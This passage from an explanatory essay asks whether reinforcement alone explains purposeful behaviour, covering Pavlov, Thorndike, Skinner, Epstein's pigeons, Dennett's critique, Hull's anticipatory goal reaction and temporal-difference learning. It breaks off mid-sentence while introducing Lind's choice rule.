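# Behaviourism and goals: can reinforcement alone explain what people, animals and machines do?

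## What behaviourism claims and what counts as a goal

Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and philosophy that explain what people and animals do by their environment and their history of learning, without appeal to mental causes. It took shape in the early twentieth century, mostly in the United States, and had its greatest influence between about 1920 and 1960. A behaviourist would explain why a rat presses a lever by describing what followed its earlier presses, while almost anyone else would say that the rat wants food. The dispute is over whether saying that the rat wants food adds anything to the record of its earlier presses and the pellets that followed.

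### From Pavlov's dogs to Skinner's lever

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov supplied the first laboratory model. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes how he moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could count the drops of saliva. One dog had learned that the beat of a metronome came before food. When the metronome started, the dog began to salivate after 9 seconds and produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. Food placed in the mouth caused salivation within a second or two, a reaction Pavlov took to be inborn. Even the sight of food was a learned signal. When a researcher named Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone and then showed them bread and meat, they did not salivate until they had eaten such food several times.

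Pavlov called the learned reaction a conditioned reflex. Psychologists now usually call it a conditioned response, meaning a response that a once neutral stimulus evokes after being paired with something significant, such as food. In the 1890s Pavlov attributed such reactions to mental processes like "choosing" or "deciding", according to *Ivan Pavlov conditioned reflexes and experimental neuroses*. By 1927 he saw no need to consider the dog's subjective state.

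Pavlov's dog got its food whatever it did. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied cases where the reward depended on what the animal did, by shutting cats in boxes that opened when the cat did the right thing, such as turning a button. The cats got out faster with practice, but only gradually. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) concluded from this that responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely to recur there, and that discomfort has the opposite effect. He called this the law of effect. He also expected timing to matter, so that a cat would learn quickly if the door opened one second after it turned the button, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

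Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, so an observer can identify it without knowing how the cat feels. He also denied that the idea of an action's result tends in itself to produce the action, a point that was disputed in the later quarrel over goals. On his account, the cat turns the button because the box and the turning have become connected, and the thought of freedom does not itself cause the action.

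*The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020) points out that Thorndike never called himself a behaviourist. The name came from John B. Watson, another American who worked on animals. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) argued that psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour and should drop all reference to consciousness. He objected partly to the method of introspection, the trained observation of one's own experience. When a psychologist failed to reproduce a result found by introspection, colleagues blamed the psychologist's training, whereas in physics they would blame the apparatus. Watson thought a science could not work this way, and proposed to write psychology in terms of stimulus, response and habit. The paper drew little attention until the early 1920s.

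Behaviourism was never uniform. Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, two leading behaviourists of the next generation, both allowed for processes between stimulus and response, and Tolman even proposed that his rats formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. B. F. Skinner, whose position became the most famous, rejected explanations that relied on such processes.

Skinner's main technical contribution was to distinguish two kinds of behaviour. Skinner (1937) gave the name *respondent* to a response that a specific stimulus elicits, as food in the mouth elicits saliva. An *operant* is behaviour with no identifiable eliciting stimulus, such as a rat's press on a lever. The experimenter has to wait for an operant to occur, so Skinner measured its strength by its frequency. Some rats never press the lever unprompted, so Skinner fed them for approaching it, then only for lifting their nose towards it, then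 for raising the front of their body, then for touching the lever, and finally only for pressing it. The same method could extend an existing response well beyond its usual range. Rats seldom press with a force above 20 grams without training, but Skinner could train them to press with 100.

Behaviourism lost ground from the late 1950s. Historians usually cite the computer, which offered a model of how a physical thing could process information, and the decline of logical positivism, which tied a statement's meaning to the observations that would verify it. They also cite new doubts about how much conditioning could explain, the best-known example being the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* says the deepest reason is that behaviourism tried to explain behaviour without asking how the actor represents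 the world. No matter how often someone has been rewarded for pointing at ice cream, she won't point at something she doesn't see as ice cream.

The change shows clearly in psychology journals. Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, examined which authors were cited together in 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990, and found a major shift between about 1955 and 1975. It is less certain how complete behaviourism's hold was before then. Braat and colleagues, who analysed 119,278 papers from American journals between 1920 and 1970, think it misleading even to ask whether behaviourism was the "dominant" school. Its decline also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Paul Meehl observed that theories in psychology tend to disappear because researchers lose interest in them. Behaviourist methods are still used in behaviour therapy and in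 laboratory work on animal learning.

### Three doctrines under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three behaviourist claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. Treating them as a single claim causes much of the confusion about behaviourism.

*Methodological behaviourism* holds that psychologists should study behaviour and leave mental states out, because a science needs evidence that everyone can inspect. Watson argued that researchers could assume consciousness is present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom without changing any experiment on behaviour. He contrasted this with the question of whether a rat learns a problem faster with five sessions a day than with one, which only observation can settle.

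*Psychological behaviourism* is the claim that outside stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcement are enough to explain what causes behaviour. For example, a hungry rat that has received food for pressing a lever while a light was on becomes more likely to press it when it is hungry and the light is on. Psychological behaviourists hold that no further explanation of the rat's behaviour is needed.

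*Analytical behaviourism* is a claim about what mental words mean. Suppose a woman believes that she has a dental appointment at two, and arrives on time. For an analytical behaviourist, her belief is just a set of tendencies, one of which is to arrive at two. On this view the belief can't have caused her to arrive, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. A well-known difficulty is that arriving at two is a sign of the belief only if she also wants to keep the appointment. The behaviourist's translation of "believes" therefore relies on another mental word, "wants", which is more awkward for a theory of goals than "believes" is.

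Whether reinforcement alone can explain apparently purposeful action is a test of psychological behaviourism. That doctrine makes a claim about where the causes of behaviour lie, so evidence can count against it. Methodological behaviourism is a rule for doing research, which may or may not be fruitful, but an experiment can't show that it is false. Analytical behaviourism depends mostly on arguments about meaning, although a related view appears among philosophers who treat a goal as a pattern in behaviour. Skinner held versions of all three doctrines at once, which may be why his critics and defenders so often argue about different claims.

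### A hungry rat at a lever

A hungry rat in a box with a light, a lever and a food tray is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary.

Suppose the light comes on shortly before each pellet drops, whatever the rat does. After enough pairings, the rat may hurry to the tray as soon as it sees the light. This is *classical conditioning*, the kind Pavlov studied, in which the food depends on a stimulus. Now suppose a pellet drops only when the rat presses the lever. If the rat starts pressing more often, that is *operant conditioning*, in which the food depends on a response.

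*Reinforcement* is the strengthening of a behaviour by what follows it. The *reward*, or reinforcer, is whatever does the strengthening. For the rat it is the pellet, and for a machine it is the score that its designers use in training. If a reinforcer is by definition something that strengthens behaviour, then saying that pressing increased because the pellet was a reinforcer explains very little. The useful discoveries are about which events strengthen which actions, and under what conditions. One such discovery is that an event that regularly comes before a reward can become a reinforcer too. If the food dispenser always clicks before a pellet drops, the click may come to strengthen pressing by itself, and psychologists then call it a *conditioned reinforcer*.

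The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system of any kind can learn to choose actions that bring reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a typical problem using four quantities: *states* (the light is on), *actions* available in each state (press, or groom), *transitions* that the actions bring about (a pellet lands in the tray), and *utilities*, which measure what a state is worth to the learner. Utilities change with need, so a pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that the learner has acquired. For example, a rat can have the policy "press when the light is on, otherwise wait" without being able to reflect on it.

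A learner can arrive at a good policy in more than one way. In *model-free learning*, the rat learns how good the results of pressing have been, but not what those results were. In effect, it stores a single number for pressing, which rises a little when a press turns out better than the rat predicted and falls when it turns out worse. Choosing is then quick and takes little computation, because the rat only has to look up this number. But the number doesn't record that pressing produces food, so if pellets lose their appeal, it stays the same until the rat presses again and finds the result worse than it predicted.

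In *model-based choice*, the rat has learned that pressing produces a pellet, and it works out what a pellet is worth at that moment, so a change in appetite can alter the choice at once. "Model" here means the learner's own picture of how its world works, not a scientist's model of the learner. Planning many steps ahead quickly becomes harder, because each possible action leads to further actions the learner has to consider. Dolan and Dayan treat the two methods as ends of a spectrum, and much human behaviour seems to draw on both.

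### When an action counts as goal-directed

In everyday speech, almost any behaviour that reliably produces the same useful result has a goal, so we would say that Thorndike's cat was trying to get out of its box. This usage is harmless, but it can't settle whether reinforcement alone explains the behaviour, because Thorndike's own reinforcement theory also predicts that the cat will get out.

Researchers on animal learning use a stricter sense, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* traces to the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. An action is goal-directed if it meets two conditions:

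- It depends on knowledge of what the action leads to.
- It depends on how much the actor wants that outcome now.

To test the first condition, experimenters deliver pellets just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone. If the rat's pressing depends on knowing that presses produce pellets, it should press less. To test the second, they make the pellets unwanted and check whether the rat presses less before it can learn from the new result of pressing (the outcome-devaluation test). If the rat fails either test, its pressing isn't goal-directed in the strict sense, even if the lever still feeds it.

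The standard contrast is with a *habit*, a learned response that its situation triggers, whatever the outcome is now worth. Habits are hard to prove. *Stimulus control of habits* points out that a rat's failure to change its behaviour is a null result. The rat might be acting from habit, or the experiment might have been too weak to detect a change.

The strict definition does not require any report of the rat's inner life, so Watson could have run both tests without breaking his own rule. Some researchers even word the conditions without mentioning knowledge. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines a goal-directed action as one "demonstrably sensitive" to changes in its causal link to its consequences and in their value. Others include an inner state in the definition. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines a goal as the internal representation of an outcome that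 the animal has currently chosen as its target because of its value. An *internal goal* in this sense is a state inside the actor that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it. It is an explanation of why the animal passed the tests, and someone who accepts the results could still propose a different one.

### Three questions and four answers

People who argue about whether the rat has a goal are often answering different questions.

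The first question is how the rat acquired the behaviour. Food followed its earlier presses, and hardly anyone disputes that this is part of the explanation. The second is what produces the pressing now. The earlier pellets are gone, so they can affect the rat today only through some change they left in it. Thorndike himself insisted that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. The change could be a link from the sight of the lever to the act of pressing, or it could be knowledge that pressing brings food. The third question is which description predicts the behaviour best. "It wants food" may predict a great deal about this rat, including things that nobody trained it to do, and may still do so even if it turns out that only habits produce the rat's behaviour.

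These questions can have different answers for the same action. A rat's lever pressing tends to be goal-directed after moderate training and becomes a habit after long training on some schedules. The pressing is reinforced throughout and may look the same, but the process that produces it changes. So an animal that learned an action by reinforcement may still be acting toward a goal. And even if we can predict what the rat will do by assuming it wants food, that doesn't show that anything inside the rat represents food.

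Four answers to whether reinforcement alone can explain behaviour have serious defenders. Skinner's answer is that behaviour seems purposeful because past consequences selected some actions over others, much as natural selection produces animals that look designed. Researchers in formal reinforcement learning answer that a system can plan by calculating with values stored from past rewards and a learned model of the world. The cognitive answer, which goes back to Tolman, is that animals act on expectations about outcomes, and that a theory without those expectations is wrong about how they behave. The interpretive answer is that having a goal just means behaving in a pattern that we can predict well by attributing goals, whatever mechanism produces it.

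Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Skinner was mostly concerned with how behaviour is acquired, the cognitive psychologists with what produces it now, and the interpretive philosophers with how best to describe it. But Skinner also thought that someone who knew how a behaviour was acquired would gain nothing by citing an inner cause, and this does contradict the cognitive psychologists' view.

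## Skinner's answer: purpose is a history of reinforcement

Skinner never denied that people seem to act for purposes, but he thought that talk of purpose was a loose way of talking about the past. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner (1953) proposed that we say a person acts because of the consequences that followed similar actions before, rather than because of the consequences that will follow. If this rewording leaves nothing out, psychology can do without goals.

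### How consequences build behaviour

Skinner's basic unit has three parts: the situation, the response, and what follows the response. Behaviour analysts, the researchers who continue his programme, call this the *three-term contingency*. For the rat, the terms are the light, the press and the pellet. Psychologists call the light a *discriminative stimulus* because presses have produced pellets when it was on and not when it was off.

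A consequence can only strengthen something the animal has already done, so the theory must explain where new actions come from. Skinner's explanation was shaping, the step-by-step method he had used on rats. Within two or three minutes, he could usually get a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall that it might never have pecked if left alone. He compared shaping to sculpting a lump of clay, in which each stage differs very little from the one before, yet the result looks designed. He admitted that the peck itself seems to appear fully formed, perhaps because pigeons inherit it.

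Reinforcement need not follow every response. A *schedule* is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced. On a ratio schedule, the rat must press a certain number of times to get a pellet. If that number varies unpredictably, rats typically press fast and seldom pause. On an interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed. If the interval is always a minute, the rat tends to pause after each pellet and press faster as the minute runs out. An experimenter can produce either pattern in the same rat, with the same pellets, by changing the rule, though an onlooker might attribute the first pattern to determination and the second to an expectation of when the pellet is due. Results like this convinced Skinner that the explanation lay in the environment.

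### Why a future goal drops out

Skinner objected to explaining actions by goals because causes come before their effects. A pellet that the rat hasn't received yet can't cause it to press the lever. When the pellet arrives, it makes later presses more likely, but it can't strengthen the press that produced it, which is already over. Skinner therefore used "operant" for the whole class of actions that have the same kind of consequence.

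Searching seems hard for Skinner to explain, because the thing sought is absent. If a pigeon has learned to peck a spot for food and the experimenter then removes the spot, the bird returns to the usual place, raises its head, cocks its eye and may peck weakly at the bare wall. Skinner's explanation is that the spot regularly came before food, so the sight of it became a conditioned reinforcer and strengthened whatever movements brought it into view. The bird keeps making those movements until they have gone unrewarded for long enough. Skinner explained a man looking for his glasses in the same way, taking "I am looking for my glasses" to mean something like "when I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses".

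But Skinner also translated the same sentence as "I shall stop what I am doing when I find my glasses", which is hard to read as a remark about the past. It gives the condition that will end the search, which is a large part of what people mean by a goal.

Much of the appeal of Skinner's account comes from its likeness to natural selection. A spider builds a web because similar behaviour caught food for earlier spiders, not because the web will catch food. According to *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior* (Catania, 2003), Skinner may have first made the comparison in *Science and Human Behavior*. He made it the framework for his whole theory in *Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981). Natural selection produces the inherited behaviour of a species, and reinforcement produces what an individual learns. Skinner thought that a culture's practices also evolve, through their consequences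 for the group.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Skinner's sharpest critics, considered selection the best part of the theory. Explanations of purpose tend to assume some purpose themselves, and Dennett (1974) argued that selection avoids this because variation and survival involve no purposes. He thought any complete psychology would need some version of the law of effect.

The comparison with natural selection is limited, though, because selection explains how behaviour came to look purposeful but not what it produced inside the animal. Natural selection had no foresight, yet it produced animals that can plan. Similarly, a history of reinforcement might leave a rat with a state that stands for food and steers it towards the lever. People who say that the rat wants food mean a present state of this kind, not that a future pellet causes its behaviour now. To answer them, Skinner needed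 an argument against *present* inner causes.

### Skipping the middle link

His best-known argument runs as follows, with thirst as the example:

1. Something done to the animal from outside changes its inner state. Going without water makes it thirsty.
2. The inner state determines what the animal does. Being thirsty, it drinks.
3. If both connections are lawful, there must also be a lawful connection between going without water and drinking.
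4. So a scientist who knows how long the animal has gone without water can predict the drinking and leave thirst out.

Let H be the animal's history, S its inner state and B its behaviour. If S = f(H) and B = g(S), then B = g(f(H)), and S no longer appears.

The logic is sound, and the conclusion is more modest than people often suppose. Skinner wrote that the objection to inner states "is not that they do not exist" but that a scientist relating behaviour to its outside causes has no use for them. He granted that if we could observe thirst independently, it would predict behaviour better than the animal's history does, because we could examine it in the present. But he argued that in practice nobody could observe thirst, or alter it except by changing the animal's environment. To make an animal thirsty, one has to withhold water or feed it salt.

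Skinner also argued that explanations by inner states are circular. If our only evidence that a man is hungry is that he eats, "he eats because he is hungry" states the same fact twice. In two of Skinner's many examples, people say that a professor walks into the wrong classroom because he is absent-minded, and that his lectures get duller over the years because his mind is failing. Each time, they invent a mental condition with exactly the properties needed to produce the behaviour. Skinner compared this to the old belief that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston.

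Some explanations are circular in this way, but whether the charge holds depends on where the evidence for the inner state comes from. Skinner acknowledged that it isn't circular to infer thirst from a day without water and then predict drinking, but he replied that we are still relying on the history of deprivation.

He also thought that people who cite inner causes stop inquiring too early. If someone says that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, we still need to know why he was hungry. Skinner wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that an inner cause explains nothing "until it has itself been explained". This standard is too strict. As Dennett (1978) pointed out in *Brainstorms*, we can explain an explosion by a spark before we know what caused the spark.

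### Thoughts as private behaviour

Watson had excluded thoughts and feelings from psychology because only the person who has them can observe them. Skinner thought this conceded too much because it left a mental world outside science. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) used the name *radical behaviourism* for an approach that includes the study of what happens inside the skin. He argued that when people introspect, they observe only a small part of their own bodies.

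Someone who snaps at a friend may say that anger made him do it, because he felt angry just before he spoke. According to Skinner, the same history produced both the anger and the remark, and the feeling is a by-product. Skinner treated thinking as behaviour too, sometimes too slight for anyone else to detect. A child who learns to add aloud and later adds silently is still doing something, and her silent adding needs an explanation just as her speech did.

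This affects how much weight we should give to people's accounts of their own goals. Skinner thought that a man walking down the street who says he is going to mail a letter is predicting his own behaviour from long experience of it. The man could be wrong. He may be carrying a letter, and may even mail it, but keep taking this walk because he has often met someone important to him on the way.

Even so, Skinner wrote that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, and that physiologists would one day describe that structure in full. So he accepted that something inside the rat produces the lever press now, but denied that introspection reveals it. His account of private events does not rule out that this structure includes something that represents food.

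### Predicting choice with a formula

At its best, Skinner's programme produced quantitative laws. Richard Herrnstein, his colleague at Harvard, studied hungry pigeons that could peck either of two keys, each of which delivered food at its own rate. Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and absolute strength of response*, found that the birds divided their pecks between the keys in roughly the same proportion as the keys divided the food. This relation is the *matching law*:

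B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of food deliveries the bird gets from them. Suppose the left key yields 30 deliveries an hour and the right key yields 10. The left key supplies 30/40 of the food, or 75%, so the law predicts that 75% of the pecks will go to that key. A bird that pecks 2,000 times an hour should peck the left key about 1,500 times. If the experimenter changes the rates so that each key yields 20 deliveries an hour, each should get about half the pecks.

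Exact matching may be a special case. J. E. R. Staddon gave pigeons food for pausing between pecks for either two to three seconds or ten to eleven seconds, and found that a power law described how they divided their responses:

B₁ / B₂ = k (R₁ / R₂)ˢ

When k and s are both 1, this is the same as the matching law. If s is 0.8, the bird with 30 and 10 deliveries an hour should give the left key about 71% of its pecks. Staddon suggested that the power law might be the more general rule. A formula with two adjustable numbers fits data more easily, but a researcher can still estimate those numbers from one set of food rates and use them to make a prediction for another set that could turn out wrong.

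The matching law predicts a pigeon's choices without reference to what the pigeon wants, so it supports Skinner's claim that behaviour can be lawfully related to its consequences. It gives much less support to his claim about purpose. Herrnstein's keys made food available at unpredictable times, so a key the bird had neglected for a while was likely to have food waiting. A pigeon trying to get as much food as possible would therefore also visit both keys, and the richer one more often. The law describes the result of the bird's choices, but not how the bird makes them.

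### The pigeons and the banana

Gradual reinforcement seemed unable to explain problem solving. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described chimpanzees that could not reach a hanging banana. After jumping without success and pacing for some minutes, one suddenly moved a crate towards the banana, climbed up and tore it down. Köhler took the suddenness of such solutions as a sign of insight.

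Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave pigeons a version of the same problem. At separate times, birds learned to push a small box towards a green spot on the chamber wall, and to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. They also learned that jumping and flying at the banana got them nothing. During this training the experimenters never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was present. In the test they hung the banana out of reach, put the box elsewhere and left out the green spot. Eleven birds took part, with different histories:

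| What the birds had learned beforehand | Birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking, and not jumping or flying | 4 | All pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it |
| The same, but without learning that jumping and flying were useless | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 |
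| Climbing and pecking, and pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly; one stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes and climbed |
| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but not climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up, though the box was already beneath it |

Three of the four birds in the top row behaved much like Köhler's chimpanzee. They stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push, correcting their direction as they went. The fourth took 24 minutes, apparently because bright filming lights disturbed it. It solved the problem within four minutes after the experimenters dimmed the lights.

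Epstein and colleagues explained the performance moment by moment. At first the box and the banana each prompted different behaviour, and the competition between the two looked like puzzlement. The bird soon stopped stretching towards the banana, which left it facing the box, the position in which it had learned to push. Once the box was under the banana, the bird saw the arrangement in which it had learned to climb.

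The differences between the groups are the best evidence here. Only birds that had learned directed pushing solved the problem efficiently, and no bird solved it without having learned to climb. Each group had only one to four birds, but a theory that credits success to a flash of insight wouldn't have predicted which birds would fail.

The birds had learned to push the box towards a green spot, but Epstein and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why they pushed it towards a banana. Their one good clue was that birds with no training in pecking the banana did not push the box towards it until they had learned to peck it. They suggested that a history of reinforcement had made the banana "important". That fits Skinner's account, but it would also fit a pigeon that had come to want the banana.

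Epstein went on to combine more skills. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) reports an experiment in which a pigeon learned to climb, to push and to peck the banana as three separate skills. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes an experiment in which he put the box behind a door. A single bird, which had also learned to open doors, quickly combined all four skills.

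Cook and Fowler (2014) later gave pigeons a version of the task and reported an "absence of means–end processing". If they are right, Epstein's pigeons solved the problem without understanding how moving the box would help. That would support Skinner's view that behaviour can look purposeful when nothing like a plan produces it, but it wouldn't show that Köhler's chimpanzee had no plan.

### What the skipped link was doing

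Skinner's argument for leaving out thirst would also apply to electrons, genes and anything else in a scientific theory that nobody can observe. The philosopher Carl Hempel set out the general version in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). He reasoned that if a theory's terms for such things fail to connect observations with one another, they are useless. If they succeed, scientists could state the connections directly and drop the terms. Either way, the terms seem unnecessary.

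Hempel rejected the conclusion because theories support probable inferences as well as strict deductions from one observation to another. In his example, a chemist who finds that a substance smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin may infer that it is white phosphorus, and will then expect it to catch fire at about 30°C. The theory need not contain a law that anything with these properties catches fire at that temperature. Without the idea of white phosphorus, the chemist would have no reason to make the prediction.

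Lutz records in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later came to think the essay's picture of scientific theories was misleading. This does little to help Skinner, since his own example shows the loss of useful inferences. He listed several ways to make someone drink: withholding water, heating the room, forcing exercise, feeding salt, and loss of blood. Suppose we also want to predict how fast the person will walk to a tap and how much she will pay for a bottle. Connecting the five causes directly to the three effects requires fifteen laws. If thirst links them, eight are enough, five for what causes thirst and three for what thirst causes. This point, usually credited to the psychologist Neal Miller, becomes more important as the number of causes and effects grows. If someone discovers a sixth cause of thirst, one new law lets us predict all three effects before anybody has tested them.

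So we can do without the middle link only if we already know every connection between history and behaviour. Otherwise, it gives us a way to predict behaviour in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

### Handing over a wallet

In his essay "Skinner Skinned", Dennett agreed with Skinner that psychology can't stop at wants and beliefs. If we say that Tom took the uptown bus because he wanted to go to Macy's and believed the store was uptown, we assume that Tom is intelligent enough to put the two together, and that intelligence is what psychology has to explain. But such explanations may still be true and useful before psychology has explained it, just as geneticists worked fruitfully with genes long before anyone knew what genes were made of.

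Dennett thought that Skinner had confused explaining with explaining away. Skinner liked to show students a pigeon that had learned to turn in circles. When they said that it hoped for food, he gave them a simpler explanation. In Dennett's view, the simplicity of the true explanation discredited the students' account. A digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, then goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times, which shows that she wasn't thinking about what she was doing. A long and complicated explanation of human behaviour might not discredit the claim that the person was thinking.

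Dennett's main example is a robbery. A man who has never been mugged hands over his wallet when someone with a gun demands it. Nobody has ever reinforced him for doing this. Apologising may have worked when people threatened him before, but he doesn't apologise to the robber. The natural explanation is that he wants to stay alive and believes the robber will shoot if he refuses. Skinner has to say that the man's past contained experiences similar to this one in whatever respect matters. Dennett compared this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. He accused Skinner of inventing external causes to fit the behaviour, much as Skinner had accused others of inventing inner ones.

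Behaviour analysts reply that the man needn't have practised giving wallets to gunmen, because reinforcing one response strengthens every other response that shares elements with it. Skinner regarded the transfer of learning to new actions as a "pseudo problem" that arises when psychologists divide behaviour into separate units and are then surprised that the animal ignores the divisions. Since childhood the man has given things up when stronger people demanded them, and doing so has usually ended the threat. On this view, handing over the wallet belongs to a class of responses that he learned long ago. He has probably also heard stories and warnings about robbery, though learning from words raises problems of its own.

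The reply is reasonable, but it predicts behaviour only if the analyst specifies the class beforehand. Epstein and colleagues knew each bird's history and varied it, so their explanation could have failed. In the robbery, complying and apologising have both worked in the past, and so, perhaps, have running away and shouting for help. We cannot tell from the account which of these the victim will do at gunpoint. If we choose "complying with threats" as the relevant class only after he hands over the wallet, we have merely redescribed what he did. An analyst could do better by measuring in advance how a particular person generalises from one kind of threat to another. Skinner's everyday examples rarely meet that standard. Epstein (1985), in *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It*, claimed that his theory of how old responses combine into new ones had proved useful in predicting intelligent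 performances in people.

Dennett suggested a test that could have supported Skinner. If people kept handing over their wallets after the robber had shown that his gun was empty, or while policemen stood on either side of him, we would have to conclude that they were more like the wasp than they seemed.

Another of his examples shows why a missing history is such a problem. Two chess programs play each other all night. Each judges positions with a formula and adjusts the formula's weights according to how well it has done. Nobody records the games. In the morning, an observer who knows chess can predict many of the programs' moves by asking which move would be best. An observer who relies on their history of reinforcement has no data to use. Yet the results of past games improved the programs, much as Skinner would have expected. Those results survive only as weights, which each program now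 uses to judge positions that are new to it.

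## The reinforcement-learning answer: stored values can produce planning

Formal reinforcement learning treats animals much like Dennett's chess programs, which kept only a set of weights from their past games. Its theories specify what numbers an animal might store from past rewards, how experience changes those numbers, and how they determine what the animal does next. If such numbers can make a raven set aside a tool for later, some behaviour that looks like planning doesn't require thought of the future.

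### Hull's attempt to derive purpose from habit

Clark Hull tried to show something similar long before Lind's simulations. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), he asked how an animal can react to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a series of events always ends in an injury, and the animal reacts to each event in turn. Each reaction produces a sensation in the animal's muscles, which is present when the next event arrives. Through conditioning, the sensation from one reaction comes to evoke the next reaction. Eventually the first event alone can set off the whole series of reactions. Because the reactions tend to run faster than the events, the animal flees before the injury occurs, which Hull called foresight.

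The reactions in the middle of such a series only prompt the next one. Hull's example was a man who tries to explain how he buttons his coat with one hand. He usually can't say, but his hand may make the movements in miniature, and then he can describe them. Hull thought these movements could shrink until they were barely detectable, and that they were a rudimentary form of thought.

Hull explained purpose by a stimulus that persists throughout a series of actions, such as hunger cramps. Because hunger is present at every step, it becomes linked to every action, presumably most strongly to the last. In Hull's illustration, the second action has a strength of 4 units, 2 from the sensation left by the first action and 2 from hunger. Hunger alone gives the final action a strength of 5, so the animal skips straight to it. Similarly, someone who has worked out 49 × 67 on paper may answer "3283"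 at once when asked again.

Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, set out a more formal version, with six postulates and thirteen theorems in the style of geometry. Its most important idea was the *fractional anticipatory goal reaction*. A rat running through a maze can't swallow food it hasn't reached, but it can salivate and make small chewing movements. Because the rat is hungry for the whole run, hunger comes to evoke these movements from the start. The movements produce sensations that accompany every turn on the way to food and so become linked to the turns. On later runs, these sensations help to produce the running that leads to the food. UTEP's *Clark Hull*, a teaching page, points out that this replaces what looks like a belief ("if I turn right, there will be food") with a chain of movements and sensations. An article from the British Psychological Society gives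 a more familiar example, the need to urinate that becomes urgent as one reaches the toilet door.

Hull used this reaction to define several ordinary words. A goal is the reinforcing state towards which the anticipatory reaction directs behaviour. An animal strives if, when something blocks its way, it switches to other actions directed at the same state. Suppose a rat has learned two routes to the same food, so that its chewing movements are linked to both. If an obstacle closes the preferred route, the rat's attempts to use it weaken, and the chewing movements can still prompt it to take the other. Hull also used the reaction to explain disappointment. An experimenter had secretly replaced the food some monkeys expected with another that they would normally accept, and they refused it. Hull attributed this to the frustration of the reaction they had prepared.

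Hull wanted to show that purpose needed no special mental cause. But his chewing movement is a state inside the animal that is tied to an outcome and steers behaviour towards it, so it seems to be an internal goal, though a crude one. Greenwald (1970), in *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control*, described Hull's mechanism as one in which an "anticipatory representation" directs performance. The physical details are less convincing. Chewing is much the same for many foods, so a rat could hardly use it to tell which food is at the end of which path. Hull also derived these reactions from his postulates without measuring them. He did suggest testing the logic by building a machine that obeyed the postulates and seeing whether it behaved as the theorems predicted.

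### How value moves backwards

Later theories dropped the chewing but kept the idea that learning at the goal spreads back to earlier steps. Conditioned reinforcement makes this possible. Once a click that precedes food becomes rewarding, whatever regularly comes before the click can become rewarding too, so an animal can learn a long series of actions even though only the last one produces food.

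*Temporal-difference learning* puts this into numbers. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each state s. When it moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, it computes an error:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves V(s) by some fraction of δ. Many versions also multiply V(s′) by a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it compares estimates at successive times. The learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because it can raise its estimate for the state it has just left if the next one is better than it had estimated. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward of 1. If every estimate starts at zero, δ is 1, so the estimate for the sound rises. Activity in the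 brain's dopamine neurons seems to track δ.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used a closely related model to ask whether stored values could explain two well-known experiments on planning in animals. Suppose an animal perceives a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B, and then encounters a new stimulus S′. The model updates two memories:

Δv(S→B) = αᵥ [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

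Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v(S→B) is the estimated value of doing B when the animal perceives S, and w(S) is the value that S itself has acquired, which makes S a conditioned reinforcer. The inborn value of the new stimulus, u(S′), is high for food and zero for a stone. The triangle means "change in". The learning rates αᵥ and α_w, between 0 and 1, set how far each memory moves towards the value of what came next. The second equation is the temporal-difference rule in other symbols.

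To choose a behaviour, the model compares the values of everything the animal could do:

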